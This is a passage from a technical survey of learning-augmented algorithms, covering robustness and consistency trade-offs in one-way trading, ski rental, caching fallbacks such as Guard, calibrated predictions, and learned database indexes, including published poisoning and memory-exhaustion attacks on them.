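Suppose the trader has one dollar to convert into pesos and M is 100. Without a forecast, the best possible ratio is about 3.63. The trader accepts a robustness of 4 to use a forecast that the rate will peak at 60.

To earn the most if the forecast is right, the trader converts only as much as the cap of 4 on the ratio requires until the rate reaches 60. If the rate climbs gradually, the trader has by then converted about 74 cents for 14.7 pesos. Converting the remaining 26 cents at the peak brings 15.3 pesos, for a total of 30, half of what the trader could have earned with hindsight. If the rate instead climbs to 59.99 and then collapses to 1, the remaining 26 cents bring only about a quarter of a peso. The total is then 15 pesos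 and the ratio is 4. A forecast error of 0.01 therefore removes the entire benefit of the forecast and leaves the trader worse off than with no forecast.

Elenter and colleagues call this *brittleness* and prove that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for one-way trading has it. However small the prediction error, some sequence of rates raises the ratio to the robustness bound. In the example, only errors in one direction have this effect, since a peak of 61 gives a ratio of just 2.03.

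Performance drops just as abruptly in a search problem. An object lies somewhere on a long straight road, and the searcher knows neither the direction nor the distance. If the searcher walks out and back on alternate sides, doubling the distance each time, the total walk is at most 9 times the direct distance, which is the best deterministic guarantee. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) examines an algorithm that shifts the turning points so that one falls on the predicted location. The searcher then walks 3 times the direct distance if the prediction is right, and never more than 9 times. But if the object lies one step past the predicted location, the searcher turns around just short of it, explores the other side, and comes back, walking about 9 times the direct distance in total.

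The fix is to aim past the prediction by a random percentage. At one setting, the expected ratio is at most 3.5 for a perfect prediction and 3.98 for one that falls 1% short, and the ratio still never exceeds 9 on any run.

Elenter and colleagues instead let the user specify a *profile*, which sets a maximum ratio for each range in which the true peak might fall. Their algorithm either produces a strategy that meets the profile or determines that none exists. In the peso example, the trader might ask for the best ratio that holds for every peak within 10% of the forecast, while keeping the cap of 4 elsewhere. That ratio is about 2.28 for any peak from 54 to 66. The trader gives up the ratio of 2 at exactly 60, which is a small loss for a guarantee across the whole band. However, the ratio still jumps to 4 for a peak just below 54, and the user has to choose the width of the band without knowing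 the error.

In tests on 100 artificial worst-case sequences, with the same M, cap and band, the profile method did 22% better on average than the Pareto-optimal algorithm. It did 20% to 50% better when the peak fell short of the forecast and 10% to 20% worse when the peak exceeded it. Elenter and colleagues concede that a steady climb followed by a collapse to the minimum never happens in real markets, but the Pareto-optimal algorithm was still brittle when they ran it on actual Bitcoin prices.

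Not every problem forces this choice. For one-max search, where the seller must accept a single offer, *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) gives an algorithm that is both Pareto-optimal and smooth. For ski rental, Benomar and Perchet vary the smoothness while keeping consistency and robustness fixed, though the smoothest version does worse on average when forecasts usually point to the right decision. Two algorithms with the same consistency and robustness can therefore perform quite differently on the forecasts they receive in practice.

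### What counts as a small error

A smoothness bound is only as informative as its measure of error. Suppose skis cost 100, the forecast is 1,000 days and the season lasts 300. The error is 700 days, and with λ = 1/2 the error-dependent bound is 15.5, which is too loose to be useful. Yet the forecast did no harm, because buying early was right for both the forecast and the actual season, and the actual ratio is 1.49. In the caching example with items a, b and c, by contrast, an average error of one position made the program 50 times worse than the optimum.

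One could instead score a ski forecast as wrong only if it falls on the wrong side of B. The forecast of 1,000 days then counts as perfect, but a forecast of 99 days gets the same score whether the season lasts 100 days or 10,000.

When an algorithm uses many predictions, the measured error also depends on how the individual errors are combined. A thousand forecasts that are each off by one have the same total error as a single forecast that is off by a thousand, but the largest error differs by a factor of a thousand. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, find no consensus on which measure to use. For caching, some researchers add up the gaps between predicted and actual request times, while others count the pages on which the predicted cache differs from the optimal one. The same predictor can score well on one measure and badly on the other,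 so nobody can rank two algorithms whose bounds use different measures. Dallot and colleagues also warn that researchers can pick a measure that makes their own algorithm look good. They instead assume that each piece of advice has a fixed probability of being bad, although they admit that error functions suit one-off problems such as ski rental better.

### Trusting the model's stated confidence

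The skier has to set λ before the prediction error is known, but many models output an estimate of their own uncertainty by then. The skier could follow forecasts more closely when this estimated uncertainty is lower.

*Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what an algorithm can achieve when its forecast is an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. A standard way to get such intervals is *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of each interval. It works with any model, but it assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

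If the coverage claim is true, the worst possible expected ratio has a simple form:

(1 − δ) · consistency + δ · robustness.

The worst distribution puts probability 1 − δ on the most damaging input that fits the forecast and probability δ on the most damaging input overall. Under this distribution, the rule from Kumar and colleagues has an expected ratio of (1 − δ)(1 + λ) + δ(1 + 1/λ). When δ is at most 1/2, λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)) minimizes this ratio, giving 1 + 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

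The table shows what happens if the skier sets λ this way and the forecast fails in 10% of cases, regardless of the model's stated reliability.

| Claimed failure rate δ | λ | Expected ratio if the claim is true | Expected ratio if 10% of forecasts fail | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.20 | 2.09 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 1.06 | 4.19 | 32.6 |

If a model's stated failure rate is 1% but its true rate is 10%, using it can leave the skier worse off than ignoring it, and ignoring it guarantees a ratio of 2. The cap on the ratio also rises with the stated confidence, so a malicious component could raise the cap at will by reporting a tiny failure rate δ.

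Sun and colleagues improve on this rule by also using the forecast itself. After a short forecast, for example, the skier buys on day B whatever δ is, which gives an expected ratio of at most 1 + δ. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (Yoshinaga and Kawase, 2026) proves that the best achievable expected ratio is a concave function of δ. Improving accuracy therefore lowers the ratio most when accuracy is already high. In the formula above, cutting the failure rate from 20% to 19% lowers the ratio by 0.015, while cutting it from 2% to 1% lowers it by 0.08. Claims of such high accuracy are also the hardest to check, since confirming a failure rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of cases.

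### Why calibration does not bound the cost

A predictor is *calibrated* if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses a predictor that gives the probability v that the season will outlast B days. If v is at most 0.8, the skier rents for B days before buying. Otherwise the skier buys after B√((1 − v)/v) days, which is day 33 when v is 0.9 and B is 100. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, the expected ratio never exceeds 1.8. On data from Citi Bike, where a rider can pay by the minute or buy a day pass, this method often cost the least of those compared.

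The worst-case guarantee, by contrast, weakens as the evidence of calibration improves. The rule takes as an input α, an upper limit on how far the stated probabilities stray from the true frequencies. For α below 1/3, its robustness is 1 + √((1 + α)/α), which is about 11 when α is 0.01, about 101 when α is 0.0001, and grows without limit as α approaches zero. In effect, α is the trust parameter, because the user can enter a larger value than the measured one. Shen and colleagues note that doing so lowers the worst-case bound and raises the expected cost.

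Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds, because a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about what will happen next. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) reviews a classic result that a forecaster who randomizes can keep the total calibration error over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The average error therefore shrinks to zero as T grows.

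Averages can also hide differences between cases. Suppose half of all skiers are beginners who quit within a week and half are instructors who stay all winter. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of a long season is perfectly calibrated but useless to all of them. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) splits the loss from acting on a predictor's probabilities into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to giving different kinds of cases the same probability. Recalibrating the predictor removes only the first part.

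For bounding harm, the most serious gap is that the probability of an event does not measure its size. In the idle-processor example, a calibrated predictor could correctly put the chance of a long idle period at 0.1%, but keeping the processor awake through that one hour-long period in a thousand would add 3,600 units of energy to the average.

Theorems that connect calibration to the quality of decisions do not cover this case. According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), a predictor is calibrated exactly when no user, in any decision problem, could gain by consistently responding to one of its forecasts as if it were another. This definition compares only different ways of using the same forecasts, which may all be poor. The related measure of how much a user can lose from miscalibration assumes bounded payoffs. Shen and colleagues add that earlier results of this type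 do not extend to the cost functions common in competitive analysis.

A safer design treats the reported confidence as another untrusted prediction. The scaffold can let confidence move λ, but never below a floor chosen in advance. With a floor of 1/4, the ski-rental cap stays at 5 even if the model always reports certainty. If a reported failure rate of 1% is accurate, the floor raises the expected ratio from 1.20 to 1.29. That increase seems reasonable for a cap that doesn't depend on the reported confidence being accurate, and the same reasoning counts against waiving a check whenever a model reports high confidence.

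Recent work extends this approach to forecasts that give a probability for every possible season length. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) caps the expected ratio at 1 + 1/λ − 1/B however wrong the predicted distribution is. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, give an algorithm that needs no trust parameter or accuracy claim. They measure error by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one, multiplied by the number of days it must move. Their algorithm's extra cost over the best policy for the true distribution is of order √B when the error is small, and grows in proportion to the error up to a ceiling of order B log B. Renting until day B, which requires no forecast, never costs more than B extra, so the algorithm's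 worst-case extra cost is higher by a factor of about log B. Cui and Dinitz prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off.

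## Switching to a safe fallback in systems that carry state

A skier buys skis at most once and so has little chance to learn from a bad forecast in a single season, but a cache evicts thousands of pages, and every *miss* (a request for a page outside the cache) is evidence about the predictor. The obvious plan for a system like the cache is to follow the model until it does badly, then switch to a *fallback*, a method with its own proved guarantee.

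The switch has to respond to losses, because a single random choice at the start between the model and the fallback leaves the worst case unbounded, as in ski rental. This is true even if the chance of following the model is only 1%.

### Two caches with different contents

Belady's rule, the best eviction rule in hindsight, evicts the page whose next request is furthest away. When it uses forecast request times, it has a consistency of 1 but no robustness, as in the earlier example with pages a, b and c.

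The two standard candidates for a fallback are LRU and Marker. LRU evicts the page that has gone unused longest and has a competitive ratio of k, the number of pages the cache holds. Marker marks each page when it is requested and evicts a random unmarked page on a miss. If it needs to evict and every page is marked, it clears all the marks and starts a new phase. Its ratio is 2H(k) − 1, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is the k-th harmonic number. For k = 100 that is about 9.4, and no randomized algorithm without predictions can guarantee less than H(k), about 5.2.

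Suppose the program switches from the model to LRU after a thousand misses. LRU's guarantee applies to a cache that LRU has managed from the start, but this cache holds the pages the model kept, which may include none of the pages LRU would have kept. Replacing them can take k fetches. Doing this once adds little to the total over a long run, but if the program switches after every bad minute, requests that favour each method in turn can force a replacement every minute. Zhao and colleagues therefore insist that a valid switching theorem must count these fetches.

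### A combination that works for any pair

*Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) does this accounting for a large class of problems called *metrical task systems*. The program is always in one of a set of states, with a known distance between any two. At each step it is given the next task's cost in each state. It then stays or moves, and the total cost of the step is the distance moved plus the task's cost in the chosen state. For a cache, the states are its possible contents.

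Their deterministic method, which adapts an older result, simulates both the model-following algorithm and the fallback from the start to track what each would have cost so far. It follows one until that algorithm's total would pass 1, then the other until its total would pass 2, then the first again until its total would pass 4, and so on, doubling the limit at each switch. The combined cost is at most 9 times that of the algorithm with the lower cost.

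The factor of 9 has the same origin as the 9 for the searcher on the long straight road. Both algorithms began in the same state, so the program can switch by going back to the start and out again. The cost of the leg back is at most the old algorithm's total so far, and the cost of the leg out is at most the new algorithm's. Suppose the run ends in the round with budget 8. The earlier rounds, including the returns to the start, have a combined cost of at most 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 14. The algorithm now in use had already passed its budget of 2, so its total C is more than 2. If C is the lower of the two algorithms' totals, the combined cost is at most 14 + C, which is less than 8C. With more rounds the factor approaches 9, and it is smaller if the other algorithm has the lower total.

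If the fallback has ratio α, the combination has a robustness of 9α, but its consistency bound is 9, so its cost could be nine times the optimum even when every prediction is right. That would defeat the purpose of using predictions. A randomized method with a much better bound keeps a probability for each algorithm, shifts probability away from whichever is doing worse, and switches between them only as often as those shifts require. Its expected cost is at most 1 + ε times that of the lower-cost algorithm, plus an amount of order D/ε, where D is the largest possible cost of a switch. Unlike the single draw at the start, these probabilities depend on observed cost, so an algorithm that keeps failing soon has almost no probability of being used.

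The extra D/ε misses can still matter when there are few requests. With k = 100 and ε = 1%, D/ε is 10,000, which is negligible over a billion requests but large enough that the bound would allow every one of a few thousand requests to miss.

The model-following half also needs care, because a prediction names the state the program should be in, and a state right next to the optimal one may have a far higher task cost. Antoniadis and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that moves to whichever state has the lowest sum of task cost and twice the distance from the predicted state. If OFF is the cost of some good solution in hindsight, and η is the total distance between the predicted states and that solution's states, the algorithm's cost is at most OFF + 4η. They prove that in some task systems no algorithm can avoid this linear growth with error, up to a constant factor. For caching they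 do better with an algorithm called Trust&Doubt, whose competitive ratio grows only with the logarithm of the error. When advice to evict a page proves wrong, Trust&Doubt ignores that advice for the rest of an interval, and it doubles the length of the interval after each failure.

### Guard: intervening only after a proven mistake

Comparing running totals detects errors slowly, because LRU itself may be far from the optimum and a model can make many mistakes before its total exceeds LRU's. Another approach recomputes the optimal solution for all past requests at every miss. This is precise, but its running time grows with the square of the number of requests.

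Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, found a cheap test that needs neither. Their framework, Guard, runs alongside a model-following algorithm A, and they call the combination Guard&A. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a phase, every page in the cache counts as old. The phase lasts until each old page has either received a request or left the cache.
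2. On a miss, if the requested page has not left the cache during this phase, A chooses what to evict from among the unprotected pages.
3. If the requested page did leave the cache during this phase, Guard evicts a random old page that has had no request yet, and protects the returning page until the phase ends.

When an evicted page returns early, A has made a mistake. Some old page has sat in the cache since the phase began without being requested, and evicting that page instead would have avoided a miss. Belady's rule never makes this mistake, so with perfect predictions Guard never intervenes, and the combination keeps A's consistency of 1.

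In the example with a two-page cache, page c arrives and replaces page b because the forecast predicts that page a will return soon. When b is requested again one request later, a is still in the cache and hasn't been requested, so Guard evicts a and protects b. The program then needs three or four fetches per cycle, depending on what it evicted when a arrived. Following the forecast blindly took about a hundred, and the optimum is two.

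Guard's robustness is 2H(k − 1) + 2, or about 12.4 for k = 100. The proof counts the new pages in each phase, meaning those not in the cache when the phase began. Over all phases, the optimum needs at least half as many fetches as there are new pages. Each new page can set off a chain of misses, in which it evicts an old page, the old page returns and evicts another at random, and so on. The random choice keeps these chains short, since it is as likely to evict the old page that returns last as the one that returns first. On average, a new page accounts for at most H(k − 1) + 1 misses, and doubling that gives the bound. Chen and colleagues also construct a case that attains it.

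The table compares Guard with methods from their survey of earlier work.

| Method | Consistency | Robustness | Robustness for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict the page with the furthest forecast request | 1 | none | none |
| Switch between that rule and LRU | 2 | 2k | 200 |
| Switch between that rule and Marker | 2 | 4H(k) − 2 | 18.7 |
| Guard with that rule | 1 | 2H(k − 1) + 2 | 12.4 |

The 2026 algorithm by Chen and colleagues lowers the robustness to H(k) plus a constant. They argue that reaching H(k) itself would mean following the prediction-free algorithm exactly and never using a prediction.

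Guard requires a base algorithm that, when its predictions are perfect, evicts disposable pages before any others. A page is disposable if the optimal solution would evict it before its next request. Chen and colleagues prove that three algorithms meet this requirement: BlindOracle, which uses forecast request times; LRB, which comes from content delivery networks and uses a yes-or-no forecast of whether a page is disposable; and Parrot, a neural network that imitates Belady's choices. The predictor can output anything, but the consistency proof fails if the base algorithm lacks this property.

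Guard also does not extend to other problems. Zhao and colleagues describe it as "not a domain-independent wrapper", because its phases and protection rules are specific to caching. Its test for a mistake relies on what optimal evictions look like when every fetch costs the same, and ski rental has no comparable test. Guard's small overhead per request excludes the time needed to run the predictor.

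### Drop or trust blindly

Dallot and colleagues offer a method that applies to almost any online algorithm. In their *unreliable-guidance model*, each prediction is a suggested answer to the current request, such as which page to evict. At every step, independently with probability β, an adversary who knows the whole input replaces a good suggestion with a bad one. Setting β to 0 gives consistency, and setting it to 1 gives robustness.

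Their *drop-or-trust-blindly compiler* turns an algorithm without predictions into one that uses them by adding a random choice at each step. With probability τ, the new algorithm follows the prediction, provided the original algorithm could have given the same answer. Otherwise it answers as the original would have. Unlike λ, the parameter τ increases with trust.

This looks a lot like the mixture that failed at the start, and the coin toss alone would not fix it. The proviso does, because a compiled version of Marker can evict only unmarked pages, whatever the model outputs, and every algorithm with that restriction has a ratio of at most k. However, Antoniadis and colleagues point out that no such algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 2, even with perfect predictions.

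Dallot and colleagues prove guarantees for three problems. In bipartite matching, customers arrive one at a time, and the program must immediately pair each with a free partner or turn the customer away. For this problem, the ratio is the number of pairs made divided by the largest number possible, so higher is better.

| Problem | Consistency | Robustness | Both at τ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching with k pages | min(2/τ, 2H(k)) | min(2H(k)/(1 − τ), k) | 4 and 20.7 for k = 100 |
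| Task system with n equally distant states | 2 + 2 · min(1/τ, (1 − τ)H(n)) | 2 + 2 · min(H(n)/(1 − τ), n − 1) | 6 and 22.7 for n = 100 |
| Bipartite matching | (1 − e^(−(1 − τ)))/(1 − τ) | max(1/2, 1 − e^(−(1 − τ))) | 0.79 and 0.5 |

Without predictions, the best possible ratio for matching is about 0.63. At τ = 1/2, the program's ratio could fall to 0.5 or reach 0.79. For caching with k = 100 and the same τ, the bound is 4.4 when a tenth of the suggestions are bad and 8 when half are. Up to a fixed additive constant, these bounds hold over any stretch of the input, which is useful when a model's accuracy changes partway through a run.

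Guard is better on both measures for caching, so the compiler's appeal is that it accepts almost any algorithm. But it does not produce a proof, and each row of the table needed its own. As written, it also does nothing for a deterministic algorithm, which has only one possible answer at each step and so never adopts a different one, though Dallot and colleagues suggest widening the set of permitted answers in some cases. They concede that independent coin tosses are the kind of assumption about the predictor they had set out to avoid. Real models tend to fail in runs, when the workload changes. The bounds in the robustness column do not need independence, since they allow every suggestion to be bad. However, the formal definition fixes the bad suggestions in advance, which excludes a malicious predictor that watches the cache and adapts to earlier coin tosses. Only the cap of k is clearly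 safe against that predictor.

### Experiments

The value of this protection depends on how often real predictors fail and how much the protection reduces performance when they don't. *Robust Learning-Augmented Caching* (Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues, 2021) tested both with Parrot on 13 memory traces from a standard set of processor benchmarks. Parrot has two outputs: the page to evict and an estimate of when a page will return. Evicting by the first output served 32.2% of requests from the cache on one trace, against 4.0% for LRU and 37.4% for the optimum. Evicting by the second did worse than LRU on 5 of the 13 traces, with a hit rate of 11.9% against 20.4% on one of them. The same network could therefore do much better or much worse than LRU, depending on the trace and on which output the cache used.

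Chłędowski and colleagues also deliberately weakened the predictor by training it on as little as 1% of the data. They concluded that simple switching, which they call "a cheap worst-case insurance", adds little overhead when the predictor is good and performs about as well as classical methods when it fails.

Guard did better still in tests on traces from the same benchmarks. With a simple predictor based on access probabilities, blind following caused 40% more misses than the optimum on average, switching to Marker 29% more, and Guard 23% more. With LRB's own predictor, LRB alone caused 28% more misses than the optimum and Guard&LRB 17% more, while LRU caused 48% more. Guard's protection therefore reduced misses even on average, presumably because these predictors fairly often make the kind of mistake it catches.

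Such averages are weak evidence about the worst case, and experimental work can use "robustness" to mean something weaker than a worst-case guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026) tests a cache with learned parameters on 5,175 production traces and measures robustness by the results on the worst trace and at the 10th percentile. A new trace could be worse than any of these. The paper also excludes traces with fewer than 100,000 objects, on the grounds that they usually come from low-priority workloads. A fallback would matter most on those traces, since the paper reports that many learned caches do extremely poorly on them.

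### What a fallback needs

Antoniadis and colleagues note that their combinations also work outside metrical task systems, as long as the program can simulate all the algorithms at once and the cost of switching between them is bounded. A cache meets both conditions easily, but many other systems do not.

The program must see its losses while there is still time to switch. A caching program sees each miss at once, and requests arrive in the same order whatever the cache contains, so it can work out how many misses the idle algorithm would have had. A program that sets prices can't make this comparison, because customers respond only to the price it charged. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Cosa and Eliáš for task systems in which the program can consult only one predictor per step and never learns how the others would have done. The program's extra cost over the best predictor is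 still of lower order than that predictor's total cost, but only if the number of predictors and the largest switching cost stay fixed. No switching rule can react to a loss while it stays hidden, as with a data leak that nobody discovers for a year.

Switching must also be practical when the program needs it. The factor of 9 depends on distances being symmetric, so that the way back is no longer than the way out. If the model can easily move into a state that is hard to leave, the proof no longer holds. For example, deleting a database takes a second, but restoring it may take weeks or be impossible. Engineers who put a fallback controller behind a learned one face the same problem, and they have to keep the system in states from which the fallback can still recover.

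The last condition is that actions be reversible, or at least that no single action can do unacceptable damage, because a budget rule reacts to losses that have already happened. Metrical task systems can include infinite costs only because the program sees the cost of every state before choosing one, and so can avoid the infinite ones. Without that preview, the model's first mistake may do irreparable damage before the fallback takes over. In a cache, the first mistake causes only one extra fetch. Where a mistake could do far more harm, as with an AI agent that can transfer money, the scaffold has to check each action before it takes effect.

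## Checking every answer: learned indexes, filters and query planners

Checking a prediction before it takes effect is easiest when a program can recognise the right answer. In a database lookup, for example, a program looking for customer number 48,213 in a sorted list can compare that number with the one at the predicted position, so a bad prediction cannot produce the wrong record. Proof checkers similarly accept any valid proof, regardless of its source. A bad model can still waste time and memory, and some designs limit this waste much better than others.

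### Predicting a position and correcting it

Most databases find records with a *B+-tree*, a shallow tree of sorted keys. A lookup takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of keys, whatever the keys are. The *learned index* of Kraska and colleagues instead uses a model to predict the key's position, then searches around the predicted position.

With a million keys, plain binary search takes about 20 comparisons, because each one halves the range and 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The cost of the doubling search described earlier, which looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away from the predicted position and then runs a binary search over the last gap, depends on the prediction:

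- If the prediction is exactly right, it takes one comparison.
- If the prediction is off by 64, it takes 13: one at the predicted position, seven going outward, and five to search the last gap of 32 positions.
- If the prediction is off by 500,000, it takes 39: one at the predicted position, 20 going outward, and 18 to search the last gap.

No prediction can push the total much above 40. If a key is not in the list, the search ends between two neighbouring keys, one smaller and one larger, which proves that the key is absent. These guarantees require only that the list is sorted and that the prediction is a valid position, and the scaffold can replace any invalid prediction with a valid one.

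The count leaves out the time needed to run the model. A large neural network could easily take longer than the 20 comparisons it is supposed to save, so most learned indexes use simple linear functions.

### Certified error and arbitrary error

Some learned indexes have a proven limit on their prediction error. *The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra, 2019) fits straight-line segments that predict a key's position in a sorted list. The algorithm extends each segment over as many keys as it can while keeping every prediction within ε positions of the truth, then starts a new one. It then fits segments to the first keys of those segments in the same way, and repeats this until a single segment remains. A lookup starts at that top segment and works down, with a short binary search at each level.

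An index of n keys needs at most about n/(2ε) segments, because a flat line through the middle of 2ε consecutive positions is never off by more than ε. For a million keys and ε = 64, that means at most 7,813 segments at the bottom level, 62 above them and one at the top. A lookup then takes about 22 comparisons, roughly the same as binary search. Regular data needs far fewer segments, and a list of consecutive integers of any length needs only one.

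Ferragina and Vinciguerra also claimed that their algorithm produces the fewest possible segments. *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues, 2025) shows that this claim is wrong and proves that the algorithm produces at most 3/2 times the minimum. The error is still at most ε.

This limit covers only segments that this particular algorithm has fitted to this particular list, so it is not robustness in the sense of earlier sections. Zhao and colleagues stress that a certified error gives no guarantee for arbitrary predictions. Suppose an engineer replaces the segments with some other model but still searches only 64 positions either side of the prediction. If the model is off by 1,000, the program will report that a stored key does not exist, which is much worse than being slow. A simple repair is to compare the key with the two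 keys at the ends of the search window and widen the window if the key lies outside it. This adds two comparisons and makes the answer correct for any model.

A learned index can't have a much better worst case than a B+-tree unless it uses a lot of memory. Croquevielle, Sokolovskii and Heinis (2026), in *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes*, prove that for most known designs, the worst-case lookup time is at least of order log(n/K), where K is the number of models that make final predictions. If K grows like the square root of n, for example, this bound is half of log n, so the improvement is at most a constant factor. Average-case results are much better. The paper cites a proof that lookups can take constant expected time when the keys are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In another result it cites, an index that accepts new keys loses its asymptotic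 advantage over B+-trees when the distribution drifts.

Liu (2024), in *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?*, finds that the PGM-index underperforms in practice despite its strong theoretical bounds. A version that mixes several search strategies ran up to 2.31 times faster than the original at a similar size.

### ALEX: measured speed without a proof

The best-known learned index for data that changes is ALEX (Ding, Minhas and colleagues, 2019). It keeps the keys in many small arrays with gaps between them, so a new key can usually go into a gap near its predicted position. Each array has its own linear model, and a doubling search corrects the model's predictions. ALEX records how long searches take and how many keys it shifts to make room. When an array fills up, ALEX uses these figures to decide whether to enlarge the array, split it in two or retrain its model.

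In tests that mixed lookups and insertions, ALEX handled up to 4.1 times as many operations per second as a B+-tree and was never slower, and its index was up to 2,000 times smaller. Ding and colleagues derive some bounds, including one on the tree's depth, but they note that the depth bound "does not reflect worst-case guarantees in practice". Inserting a key into a long run without gaps can require shifting half of the run. A later benchmark, *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?* (2022), calls a multi-threaded version of ALEX "almost ready" for general use. It reports that this version performs poorly when the data is hard to model and there are many insertions, a combination it describes as uncommon.

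ALEX's lookups remain correct even if a model's predictions are badly wrong, because it uses a doubling search with no fixed window. The PGM-index has a proven limit on lookup time, but its correctness depends on the certified error bound being right.

### Attacks on time and memory

An attacker who cannot make an index return a wrong record can still try to make it slow or large. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) describes one such attack, *poisoning*, which adds chosen keys to the data before training. Each added key shifts every later key by one position, so a few additions can distort the whole curve the model has to fit. With up to 20% added keys, the mean squared error of a single linear model rose by up to 100 times. In an index made of many such models, the error of an individual model rose by up to 3,000 times.

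The effect on lookups is smaller than these figures suggest. Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured squared error rather than lookup time because the code for the original learned index was not public. A 3,000-fold rise in squared error means that typical predictions are about 55 times further off. Finding the right position then takes about six more comparisons with binary search, or twelve with doubling search.

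*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives a method for computing an upper bound on the squared error an attacker can cause by adding a given number of keys. In 3,000 test cases, the bound was at most 1.25 times the error caused by the existing attack, so a stronger attack on a single linear model could do little more damage.

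The same researchers, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, then published *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026), in which they added keys chosen to make the algorithm start new segments as often as possible. The table shows the results for ε = 128 when the added keys equalled 10% of the original number.

| Data set | PGM size before | PGM size after | B+-tree size after | PGM lookup after | B+-tree lookup after |
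|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCSB (user IDs) | 0.01 MB | 1.2 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.79 µs | 0.80 µs |
| Longitudes | 0.2 MB | 1.4 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.85 µs | 0.80 µs |
| Amazon | 4.2 MB | 10.5 MB | 62.3 MB | 0.96 µs | 0.95 µs |
| OpenStreetMap | 10.4 MB | 15.7 MB | 62.3 MB | 1.03 µs | 0.93 µs |
| Facebook | 4.0 MB | 5.9 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.78 µs | 0.80 µs |

On the YCSB data, the attack made the PGM-index grow by a factor of 120, while random additions only doubled it. Lookups slowed by at most 22% on any data set. The attack barely affected the B+-tree, which grew by about 10%, as the data did. The poisoned PGM-index was still smaller than the B+-tree on every data set and about as fast on most of them. The YCSB index ended up with 79,800 segments, well below the worst-case limit of about 860,000.

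Sato and colleagues conclude that a worst-case guarantee alone does not make an index robust, because people adopt the index for performance far better than it guarantees, and an attacker can remove much of that advantage. A larger ε compresses the data more but also makes the attack stronger. On the YCSB data, the attack increased the number of segments 11.6-fold with ε = 16 and 120-fold with ε = 128.

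ALEX, which has no such limit, can fail completely. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, crashed it by inserting the same key over and over. Suppose one array covers keys from 10 to 20 and already holds 200 copies of the key 13. The attack then works as follows:

1. One more copy raises the array's running cost above a threshold, so ALEX splits the array by halving its range of keys.
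2. All 201 copies land in the half that covers 10 to 15. That array is still too costly, so ALEX splits it again, and then again, but no split can separate identical keys.
3. Each split can double the table of pointers in the level above, until the machine has no memory left.

Between 423 and 692 insertions exhausted the memory of machines with 64 to 384 gigabytes. The attacker needs permission to insert keys and a database that allows duplicates, but doesn't need to know anything about the data.

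Yang and colleagues then tried a patch that enlarges the array instead of splitting it. This stops the memory attack, but every enlargement retrains a model, and an attacker can trigger retraining repeatedly. Throughput on the patched version fell by a factor of up to 1,641. The original ALEX slowed by a factor of 2.1 to 8.8 when half the operations were insertions, and by up to 12 when most were lookups, except on two data sets where it ran out of memory first.

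A later paper, *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026), found smaller effects. Poisoning the data before building the index slowed ALEX's lookups by at most 3%, and inserting keys while the index was running slowed them by up to 2.8 times. Random insertions often did as much damage as insertions planned with full knowledge of the index. Jue used smaller data sets and timed only the lookups between batches of insertions, not the insertions themselves.

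None of these attacks produces a wrong record, but the memory attack can stop the server from returning any record. Computer scientists call a program *partially correct* if any answer it gives is right, and *totally correct* if it also always finishes. Checking answers provides only partial correctness, and total correctness requires a bound on the resources used. The memory attack also exploits the rule for splitting arrays, which is ordinary code, and would work even if every model were fitted perfectly. A scaffold therefore needs proven limits on its own time and memory, as well as a check on what the learned component returns.

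### Designs with worst-case limits

Gæde and colleagues give such limits for a PGM-index whose data changes. The usual method keeps several separate indexes of different sizes and merges them from time to time. Updates are fast on average, but a single one can be slow. After many deletions, a range query (a request for all keys in a range) may also have to scan deleted entries. Their version guarantees that every update takes time of order ε + log² n and that range queries stay fast after deletions. In their experiments, though, ordinary updates were slower than with the usual method.

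Another approach tolerates arbitrary predictions. A *skip list* is a sorted list with several layers of shortcuts, and a learned version puts the keys predicted to be popular in the upper layers, where searches find them sooner. *Learning-Augmented Search Data Structures* (2024) adds an ordinary skip list underneath for keys with low predicted popularity. The expected search time is within a constant factor of the best possible skip list's when the predictions are correct, and within a constant factor of an ordinary skip list's, which is of order log n, when they are wrong. *Robust Learning-Augmented Dictionaries* (2024) proposes a similar structure with the same aims. These are true consistency and robustness guarantees, although they cover expected time and not every search.

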